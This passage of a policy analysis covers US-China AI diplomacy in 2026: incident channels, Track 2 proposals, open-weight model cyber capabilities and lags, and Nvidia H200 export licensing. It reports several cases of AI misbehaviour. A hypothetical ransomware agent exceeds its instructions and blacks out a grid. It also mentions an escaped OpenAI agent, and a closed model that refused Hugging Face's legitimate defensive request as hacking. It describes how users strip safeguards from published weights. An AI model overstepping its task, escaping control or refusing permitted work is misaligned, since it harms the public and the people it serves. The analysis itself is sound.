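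In nuclear command, AI could mislead the people who make decisions even if it never controls a weapon. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, argues in *Great Power Rivalry, Shared Responsibilities* that AI speeds up decisions, makes officials more dependent on automated systems and creates new ways for them to misread each other. Sun reasons from how such systems work and does not cite an accident. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* gives two examples of how AI might mislead officials: a model could misjudge an adversary's intentions, or recommend a threat or a show of force with more confidence than the evidence allows.

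Both governments have reason to fear military AI, because either could be harmed by the other's mistakes, but both also want the military advantage. Chan expected neither to accept binding limits, although he thought Xi might want official talks on military AI to lower the risk of miscalculation. Wang (2026) also warned in the South China Morning Post article *Could military AI use be on the agenda* that the two sides might struggle to agree. The Los Angeles Times called regulating AI in the two armed forces "an almost unfathomable goal", because trust was lowest in that area and compliance would be hardest to check.

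A government could still discuss how to test such systems without revealing where it uses them. CSIS suggests testing whether a model tends to recommend escalation, is biased against particular countries, invents facts when uncertain, or can be manipulated. Both militaries could run the same kinds of test on their own systems and keep the results private.

### Accidents mistaken for attacks

Any of these failures could become much worse if the other government mistook it for a deliberate act. Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that AI makes this mistake more likely because a government will find it harder to tell a malfunction from an attack as systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. The systems also act quickly, which leaves less time to determine which it is. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that an AI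 system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

The suspicion would have some basis. CSIS listed hacking by groups linked to the Chinese state among the problems the Beijing summit left unresolved, and Xi had complained to Trump about American hacking.

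The obvious remedy is a direct line for asking what happened. According to Chen, Kwan Yee Ng of the consultancy Concordia AI proposed a "no-blame" version, on which either side could report a suspected AI incident without accusing the other. The two governments agreed to set up an incident channel in September 2026, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). However, the two armed forces already have a hotline, and US officials have complained that China often did not answer it.

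### The proposals from Brookings and Tsinghua

Chan made three proposals concerning non-state actors: common safety guidelines, shared information about misuse and an emergency line. In his interview with Hass just before the summit, he said the guidelines would not be binding.

MacCarthy and Schonander, also writing for Brookings, proposed a more modest plan in July, in which technical experts from both countries would regularly discuss a short list of risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander called this approach "parallel", a word they borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. They saw the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a model, because each country had made the commitment for its own reasons. They wanted the talks to exclude export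 controls, Chinese access to American models, and pressure on China to stop publishing its models.

Others wanted the talks to go further. McGuire hoped for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American AI. The analyst Paul Triolo thought the governments could define red lines for hacking, biology and military escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander replied that red lines might come later, once the two sides had some trust. Their approach requires much less trust at the start, but it gives neither government any assurance that the other will act on what it learns.

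Shortly before the summit, Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, had called sweeping agreements unrealistic and named four places to begin:

- technical exchanges on how to evaluate the safety of AI
- joint or parallel exercises based on imagined accidents and misunderstandings
- talks about terms and ways of classifying risk
- a way to communicate about incidents, especially when nobody knows who caused them

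In September she added that the governments could agree which kinds of infrastructure deserve special protection and draw up voluntary lists of unacceptable AI-enabled hacking. She suggested starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because officials have the authority to handle a crisis but most people who understand advanced AI work in companies and universities. She also wanted both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of talks. MacCarthy and Schonander would presumably object, since they wanted to keep chip policy separate.

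*How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (Sun, 2026) proposed inviting Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, and later extending that principle to other powerful weapons. Sun thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command was unrealistic, so he suggested that experts break the command process into steps, assess the risk at each and look for red lines both governments could accept. He wanted to leave substantive military talks for later. On civilian AI, he proposed common ways of grading risks, including loss of control and terrorist misuse, along with discussions of jobs, climate forecasting and public health.

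All of them wanted a limited start and some shared way of assessing risks. Chan and Xiao both made an emergency channel one of their main proposals, and MacCarthy and Schonander suggested that officials might contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Sun's two essays do not propose one. The Chinese scholars had a broader agenda. Xiao thought child safety and employment might be the easiest subjects on which to show goodwill, while MacCarthy and Schonander kept to technical dangers.

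This agreement among the scholars is encouraging, but none of them speaks for a government. Their views are also not independent, because they have had ample chance to influence each other over years of Track 2 talks.

### A blackout, step by step

Suppose a criminal gang wants a ransom from an American electricity company. It rents computers in China to run an AI agent, which it instructs to lock the company's office files. The agent gets further into the network than the gang intended and disrupts the equipment that controls the grid, cutting off power to two million people in January.

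In the scenario without any of the proposed measures, American investigators trace the activity to China within a few hours. They remember earlier Chinese state hacking and assume that a gang could not have done this alone. A call on the military hotline goes unanswered. The president's advisers prepare to disable some Chinese networks in return. Chinese officials, who know nothing about the gang, detect the preparations and conclude that the United States is about to launch an unprovoked attack.

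Chan's common guidelines would help before the blackout. If developers in both countries had trained their models to refuse such work, the gang could not have just picked the more permissive country's model. It might still have found a published model and removed the safeguards, so the guidelines would only have made the attack slower and harder.

Sharing information about AI misuse could also help early in an investigation. For example, a Chinese company might have blocked the same gang a month earlier and reported its methods to Beijing. If Beijing had shared that report with Washington, American investigators might recognise the methods and have a suspect other than the Chinese government.

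Officials who have exchanged test results from simulated attacks on industrial equipment know that an AI agent can do work that once suggested a well-funded state. When they investigate a real attack, they are less likely to treat its sophistication as proof of who ordered it.

With shared definitions, each government would know what it must do next in an incident. Suppose the two have agreed that power grids are protected and that a blackout above a certain size is a serious incident. If one occurred, an American duty officer would know to call Beijing, and Beijing would know that the call was a request for information under an agreed procedure, not yet an accusation.

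If the two governments had held a joint exercise earlier, they would have known whom to call in the middle of the night and what they could ask for. They might also have learned that the people with the authority to answer might not understand the technical evidence, and each government could then have had an engineer on call as well.

The American officer calls the Chinese contact during the first hour. The contact says the Chinese government is not responsible, which proves little, because a guilty government would say the same. But he can have the rented computers shut down and send records showing who paid for them and what instructions the agent received. American investigators can check those records against what they find in the company's network. If they match, the president has a reason to hold back while the police look for the gang. If the contact refuses to send anything, or the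 records look false, the Americans will probably suspect Beijing more than before the call.

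## Can the two countries keep published models away from non-state actors?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, neither government can take the model back from criminals or terrorists. The governments could only influence which models developers publish in future, and when. This is a serious difficulty for the plan Bessent announced in Beijing to keep powerful models from non-state actors, because it requires someone to control access to those models. Anthropic could do this for Mythos, but nobody can do it for the DeepSeek models Bessent also mentioned.

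### Hosted models and published ones

A company that hosts a model on its own computers handles every request, so it can check who its customers are, look for signs of an attack and ban the people responsible. It can filter out dangerous questions and improve the filters when they fail. It can also withdraw the model. Under the US ban on foreign users in June, Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

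A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model on private machines that nobody monitors. A cloud company that rents out a published model can still screen its own customers, but not people who run the model elsewhere.

Publication also helps defenders. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending confidential data to the developer, and nobody can cut off its access. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, Hugging Face turned to Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 against the escaped OpenAI agent only after an American closed model misread its request for help as attempted hacking and refused. A ban on publishing GLM-5.2 to keep it from criminals might also have kept it from Hugging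 Face.

### How long does restricted access protect anyone?

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. On 3 December the leader was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that it scored 337 on a general index of ability, compared with 368 for the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323.

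The Chinese models are widely used. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In August, eight of the ten models that processed the most text there were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI traffic, and its customers may be unusually willing to switch models. But Chinese open models also overtook American ones in downloads in 2025, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

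Estimates of how far these models trail the closed ones vary with the ability tested and the model chosen. Raschka counts the days between an open-weight model's release and the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score. By that measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own general index since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 in April and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

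Hacking ability is more relevant to Bessent's aim. AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models. The open-weight models it had tested through most of 2025 were six to ten months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model.

Suppose a dangerous ability first appeared in a closed model on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Adding each lag to that date shows roughly when anyone could have downloaded a model with the same ability.

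| Source of the estimate | What it measured | Lag | Ability available to download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 10 June |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average for 2026 | 4 months | Early August |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | Early August to early November |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Early October to early November |
| Digital Watch | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | 8 months | Early December |

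These dates are based on the assumption that the next dangerous ability will spread as quickly as earlier ones did. AISI warns against assuming this for Mythos, because its results do not show whether open-weight models will make as large a jump.

Tests of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, offer a partial check. AISI and CAISI gave it the simulated company network that Mythos had taken over in three of ten attempts, and Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten (CAISI 2026). Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement, so the public could then download a model that occasionally carried out the whole simulated attack. But Kimi K3 was much less reliable than the best American models, completing 17 of the 32 steps on average while they averaged 28.5. In a separate test on flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while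 the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

Defenders cannot use all of this time. Suppose it takes a month to find and repair a flaw, and a small hospital needs two more months to install the repair. The hospital has a month to spare if the lag is four months, but if the lag is 64 days, it stays exposed for about a month after attackers can download the model. Organisations outside Anthropic's partner programme, including every Chinese one, were worse off. They could install repairs to software that they and the partners both used, but they could not use Mythos to search their own systems for flaws.

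### What could the governments ask of developers?

Testing before publication is the easiest measure to arrange. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July, eleven days before it published the weights, and CAISI and AISI released their test results in between. The agencies could run only some of their usual tests, but they found that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting cyberattacks. Neither agency had the power to delay publication, so Moonshot was able to publish the weights anyway.

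Tests on an open-weight model also have to account for how users will modify it later. A hosted model that would be dangerous without safeguards may be acceptable if its safeguards are good, but before an open-weight model is published, testers have to assess it without them. Testers may also miss improvements that users make. AISI thought its tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it had not tried to get the best possible performance from them.

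The two governments could instead agree on a threshold above which developers would withhold the weights, but they would have to choose it carefully. A rule against publishing any model that can complete the simulated network attack even once would have covered Kimi K3, but a rule limited to models that can take full control of a target in the browser test would not. The security company Irregular runs a harder set of hacking tasks on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving some of them in early 2026, and Kimi K3 did so soon afterwards, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. If officials based the threshold on such a test, they might have only a few months between the first warning and the first model they needed to stop.

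Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that a test score also leaves out the attacker's skill and money. Anthropic's experts had used Mythos and a great deal of computing power to find the flaws in important software. A senior engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that publication changed little because most people lacked the hardware to run the largest models at a dangerous scale. Hardware is a weaker barrier than it sounds, because attackers can rent it. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with $85 for a similar closed model. A company that rents hardware to an attacker could at least notice what he is doing.

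A developer could give defenders more time by releasing a model in stages, first to security teams, then to ordinary customers as a hosted service, and publishing the weights last. Anthropic took the first two steps with Mythos and Fable, about two months apart, but never published the weights. The extra time lasts only until someone else publishes an equally capable model.

That condition is why both countries would have to take part. On 3 December, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier, while the American model Ergo, from Amazon, matched a level reached 177 days earlier. If only the Chinese developers had withheld their models, the best published model would have been about six months behind the closed ones instead of about three, and American developers would have taken over the market for open models.

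The remaining measures change the model itself, so they could in principle survive publication. One is to remove dangerous material from the model's training text. Webster lists this among ways to limit the risk from biological and chemical weapons, where a developer can try to leave out specific knowledge. It looks less promising against hacking, which draws on the same general programming ability that customers pay for.

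Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI found that people with access to the weights can often easily undo this training. Even before any such tampering, DeepSeek V4-Pro only occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and its refusals did not prevent the tests. MacCarthy and Schonander call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think the two countries should work on it together. Safeguards that are hard to alter would be especially useful to the talks, because governments could then reduce misuse without asking any company to stop publishing. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though several together could reduce the risk.

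### Why China lets its companies publish

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights, and Webster infers from the continued releases that the government has not found the risk unacceptable. It has several reasons to favor publication. Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 percent of America's, according to Cheung and Wang. Publishing lets outside developers improve and run the models on their own hardware, and lets Chinese chipmakers adapt their products to the models. The government, banks and the armed forces can also run published models offline on secret data, without relying on a foreign company that might cut them off.

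The companies have commercial motives too. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer in 2025 that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's hosted service, so the company had to publish its models to enter that market. Published models also support Beijing's offer to help poorer countries develop AI. Singapore has already built a national model on Alibaba's Qwen.

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (quoted in The Wire China, *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). But he also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster takes the speech as a sign that Beijing has not decided how to balance openness and security.

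China already requires developers to submit AI services to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. That review concentrates on political and other content, so it offers little protection against a foreign gang that downloads a model. In 2025 the regulator also urged developers of open models to assess security flaws more thoroughly. Some Chinese legal scholars want to go further. At a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier open models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models that affect national security would generally stay unpublished. Huang Li proposed barring the publication of any model whose weights could help someone make biological or chemical weapons.

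China's Commerce Ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models, and the options went as far as a ban on public release, according to Reuters reporting that CNAS (2026) summarised. The ministry may have been more concerned with protecting a national asset than with preventing misuse, since Cheung and Wang write that officials at the meetings also raised the leakage and theft of Chinese AI technology.

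Webster suggests that Beijing may also have reason to wait because American models are ahead. Chinese officials may expect the Americans to run into new dangers first, which would give China time to block similar releases of its own. That would work only if the Americans noticed the dangers and made them public. The AI dialogue could help if the Americans used it to warn Beijing early about what a closed model can do, so that Beijing knew which coming releases to examine. But such a warning would also reveal to a competitor what American companies had achieved.

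### Washington's two policies on open models

The Trump administration wants American companies to release more open-weight models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 said such models had "geostrategic value". American law also gives officials little control over published weights. A Biden-era rule from January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect.

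After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, American officials accused the company of distillation, or training on the outputs of another model, in this case one of Anthropic's. Moonshot denied it. The officials suggested using emergency powers to restrict business with Chinese models, banning government use of them and issuing formal security warnings. The Commerce Department had already considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List in 2025, according to an Axios report summarised in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Listing them would have effectively blocked Americans from accessing their technology without a licence.

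American companies that relied on the models objected. In a letter, 179 AI companies asked the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. Anthropic did not sign. According to Just Security, the company opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted measures against distillation and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Zhou (2026) wrote in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation.

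The US government did act against one company, DeepSeek. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, including other companies' products built with its models. The order is dated 24 July, but the public notice appeared only in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). On 21 October, China's Commerce Ministry called the move discriminatory and asked the United States to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

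Such restrictions may protect American government data, but they do little about non-state actors, who aren't bound by government purchasing rules. Even a complete American ban would mainly stop law-abiding companies and researchers, as the reporter Tony Peng argued in a remark quoted in Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The article nevertheless argues that the government should review open-weight models before release and find some way to restrict those that fail. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

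### Should the talks cover open weights?

Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper made the fullest case for putting the subject on the agenda in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026). They proposed a joint working group of technical and policy experts that would start by exchanging best practices and might later write common standards for high-risk open models. They argued that both governments want open models to flourish, and that a disaster involving one could turn the public in both countries against such models.

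Loke and Casper also argue that open models make it easy to check whether a country is keeping its word. Anyone can download the weights and test them, so the two governments would not have to trust each other or open their laboratories to inspectors. This is an advantage over closed models, but the testing happens after publication. If American testers find that a Chinese model exceeds an agreed threshold, attackers may already have downloaded it. The threat of discovery could still deter a company or government that cared about its reputation, and a requirement to let both countries test a model before publication would solve much of this problem.

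Just Security suggested going further by using the AI dialogue planned for September to invite China to help build a neutral international testing agency whose results all governments would accept. Chinese companies might submit more readily to such an agency than to an American one. Each government would still need to enforce the results at home, and Asia Society found that no single American institution was clearly in charge of evaluating models or deciding on their release.

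MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss how to make open models more secure, but they oppose using the talks to press China to restrict them. They argue that Beijing would see this pressure as another attempt to hold back its AI industry, and that the demand would contradict Washington's support for its own open models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan had similarly warned against using AI security as a reason to restrict open-source models. The July accusations against Moonshot made this suspicion more plausible, because the same officials who might propose a safety threshold were looking for ways to keep a cheap competitor out of the American market. An agreed threshold would be easier to defend if it applied equally to Amazon and Moonshot.

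In November, Bessent still described keeping the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead can give defenders with access to the best American models a few months to find flaws first, but it doesn't stop attackers from using the Chinese models they already have on their own computers.

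## What part did Nvidia's chips and the technology executives play?

Nvidia's chips came up in Beijing alongside the AI talks, but there is little evidence that either government traded one for the other. Before the presidents met, the US government had licensed about ten Chinese firms to buy the H200, and the Chinese government was holding back the purchases. Nvidia sold some of the chips over the following months but stopped selling them in November, while the AI dialogue continued. No official is known to have given the executives on the trip a role in the AI talks.

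### The H200 and its rivals

Training a large AI model mostly involves multiplying and adding very large grids of numbers. A chip like the H200 does thousands of these calculations at once, and developers link thousands of chips together for a single training run. According to Nvidia's specifications, one H200 performs just under 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, and has 141 gigabytes of fast memory.

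The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. At the time of the summit, Nvidia's best chips were from the next generation, Blackwell, which export controls kept out of China. A Blackwell B200 does more than twice as many operations per second as an H200. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that systems from its newer Vera Rubin generation had shipped, which put the H200 two generations behind.

The main Chinese alternative to the H200 was the Ascend 910C, a 2025 chip from the technology company Huawei. Outside estimates put it at about 800 trillion of the same operations a second, or four fifths of the H200's speed. Chip speed alone overstates Huawei's position, because the company could make far fewer chips than Nvidia and most AI developers had written their software for Nvidia's. Chinese AI companies therefore had good reason to want the H200, but Beijing could tell them to buy Huawei's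 chips instead.

### How Washington came to license the sales

The US government has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and has tightened the rules "in fits and starts", according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under those rules the Commerce Department normally refused licences for chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent. In January 2026 the department amended its rules to match and began to judge applications case by case.

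The Next Web listed the terms at the time of the summit:

- Nvidia could send China no more than half as many H200s as it sold in the United States.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States had to check each shipment.
- Chinese buyers had to certify that they would not use the chips for military purposes.
- The US government took 25 percent of the revenue.

Nvidia had to route the chips through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). This was presumably because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The laboratory could confirm which chips were in a shipment but could not track them afterwards, so the ban on military use depended largely on the buyer's assurances.

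Huang had argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China. In April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country". The administration argued, as Huang did publicly, that the H200 was a generation behind Blackwell and that the sales would bring revenue and jobs to America. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, called the sales dangerous and a threat to the American lead in AI. Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned against selling China things it could copy. Even without copying the chips, a competitor can use them to train better models.

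The sales also risked narrowing the American lead that Bessent argued had made the AI talks possible, because a shortage of computing power was one of the main things holding Chinese developers back.

### Licences without deliveries

Shortly before the presidents met on 14 May, the US government had cleared roughly ten Chinese firms to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not shipped them any. The firms included Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD.com and Lenovo.

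Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the first official figures for the licences on 19 November, using his powers under the export control law (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved shipments of 879,000 chips made by Nvidia and its American competitor AMD. The total included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Tencent's figure is twice the limit that journalists reported in May. The company may have had more than one licence, or licences for both makers' chips.

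On the flight home, Trump explained the missing deliveries by saying that China needed the H200 but "chose not to" buy it because "they want to try and develop their own", according to the transcript from Senate Democrats. Later reporting supports him. In August the Financial Times found that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their H200s outside mainland China to help domestic chipmakers grow, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

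China's AI developers wanted the best chips they could get, while Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers needed orders to pay for better products. A company that filled its data centres with H200s would also depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time. The Chinese government compromised by issuing import licences case by case for small batches and letting companies keep the rest outside the mainland. Regulators told companies they could ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so Washington could count these shipments as sales to China even though the chips stayed out of the mainland market that Beijing was protecting.

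### The executives and the conflicting statements

The business leaders on the trip had large interests in China. Musk's Tesla has a factory in Shanghai, and Apple, which Cook ran, relies on Chinese factories to assemble most of its phones. Musk also had a direct stake in AI through his model developer, xAI. Huang had the most to gain from a decision on chips. He joined the trip only in Alaska, which suggests the White House had not planned it around the H200, although the presidents could have discussed the chip without him.

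Trump's remarks after the summit suggest that he valued the executives mainly for the orders their companies might win. On the plane he brought up the Boeing order himself, along with 400 to 450 General Electric engines for it, but he did not mention chips until a reporter asked whether the H200 had come up.

Asked whether he and Xi had discussed Nvidia's H200 chip, Trump first said they had not, then said they had. He added that "we haven't budged" but "something could happen on that". The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported only his second answer.

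Trade Representative Jamieson Greer had said the day before that chip controls were not a major topic. His statement is consistent with Trump's answer if the H200 came up in conversation but nobody negotiated over the rules. Greer was talking about the controls, which also covered Blackwell and chipmaking machines, while Trump was talking about one product that the controls already allowed. Bessent's remark that the latest clearance was "news to me" also suggests that there was no negotiation, since he was running the economic side of the summit and would probably have been involved in a bargain over chips.

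### From the first deliveries to the November halt

Deliveries began slowly. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in mainland China, a tenth of the 100,000 that the Financial Times understood each could buy. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) judged that these deliveries came too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips had already taken over the market.

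Sales then picked up. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the three months to 25 October, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was a large sum for a trade Kessler had called trivial in July, but only about 2 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue for the quarter.

Chinese customers evidently still wanted the chips. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* describes a university purchase in October that listed two H200s at 437,350 yuan (roughly $60,000) each. It also estimates that 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to believe, because if Nvidia had sold all of them in the third quarter, it would have received only about $4,000 for each. The estimate could be right only if most of the stock was still unsold or had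 come through some other route.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping the chips to China. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company's forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

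### The rule on rented computing

The US government had meanwhile tightened its chip controls. Until November, Chinese companies that could not legally buy advanced Nvidia chips could still rent time on them in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The Commerce Department filed a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

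Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The department set the limit at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 scores 15,832, so a data centre reaches the limit when it provides Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H200s. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about thirteen times that many H200s in the mainland.

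Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among data centres that function as one. Morrison Foerster says the rule also covers a centre that takes on Chinese customers after it has received its chips. Centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The department also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it saw a risk that buyers would pass them on. It made an exception for American companies operating there.

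The new rule could matter more to Chinese developers than the halt in H200 sales. Overseas data centres could rent them Blackwell chips, which they could not buy at all. Renting also suited Beijing's industrial policy because it gave AI companies computing power without filling mainland data centres with foreign hardware.

The rule also connected chip policy to the people in charge of the AI dialogue. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). In May, Bessent had told CNBC that chip licences were a matter for Commerce. Six months later, his department was helping to write the restrictions while he led the talks with Beijing.

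### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive and left its board on 12 November. Nvidia gave no reason in its announcement. It named its chief financial officer, Kress, as interim chief executive and Harvey Jones as the first chair of its board.

Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that Huang had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that Nvidia supplies. Technopolis News reports that investigators were looking into whether Megaspeed had smuggled Nvidia chips into China. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) also reports allegations that the woman was a Chinese spy, which Beijing denied. None of these reports establishes that the relationship influenced the H200 licences.

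The affair made the sales harder to defend. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reported that the sales had come under closer scrutiny. Huang agreed to a closed-door interview with three House committees on 1 December, and Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security. The company had also lost its best-known advocate of selling to China, who could take his case directly to the president.

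The scandal is less likely to have produced the November rule, because the rule is long and technical and, according to Morrison Foerster, the industry had generally expected some of its provisions. The scandal may have affected the rule's timing.

### Were the chips a price for the talks?

American officials had already rejected a trade between chips and AI safety in 2024. In May 2026, the clearance of ten Chinese buyers and the announcement of the AI talks came within days of each other. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licensing arrangement as negotiated by Washington and Beijing, which suggests that the two governments bargained over chips at some point.

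But Trump had approved H200 sales five months before the summit, in return for the 25 percent share. Technopolis News attributes the arrangement to Huang and Trump, not to the two governments. If the governments did negotiate it, the exchange more likely involved rare earths than AI. The Next Web treats rare earths and chips as part of the same negotiation, and notes that China's rare earth exports were still about half what they were before Beijing restricted them.

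Access to the H200 would also have been a strange concession to offer in return for AI talks. China's government was discouraging companies from importing the chip, and Reuters' source said Beijing itself had proposed formal talks, so the United States had little need to offer anything for them. Beijing might still have valued a licence as a step towards ending the export controls, even if it did not want many of the chips.

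The events of November are the best evidence against a trade of chips for talks. The new rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Nvidia had announced its halt two days earlier. If China had agreed to the talks in exchange for chips, this would have been a good time to withdraw, but the presidents still discussed AI. American officials had said beforehand that Trump did not plan to raise Nvidia with Xi. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua had asked both governments to avoid new technology restrictions just before a round of talks. The US imposed one anyway, and this did not end the talks.

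China may have agreed to talk in the hope of getting the controls eased later, even without a promise from Trump, and this looser connection is harder to rule out. Its delegates had brought up the controls in Geneva, and in October its Commerce Ministry cited the AI dialogue when it protested against the American action on DeepSeek. Trump's remark that "something could happen" on the H200, though not a commitment, would have encouraged that hope.

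## What did each government want from the talks?

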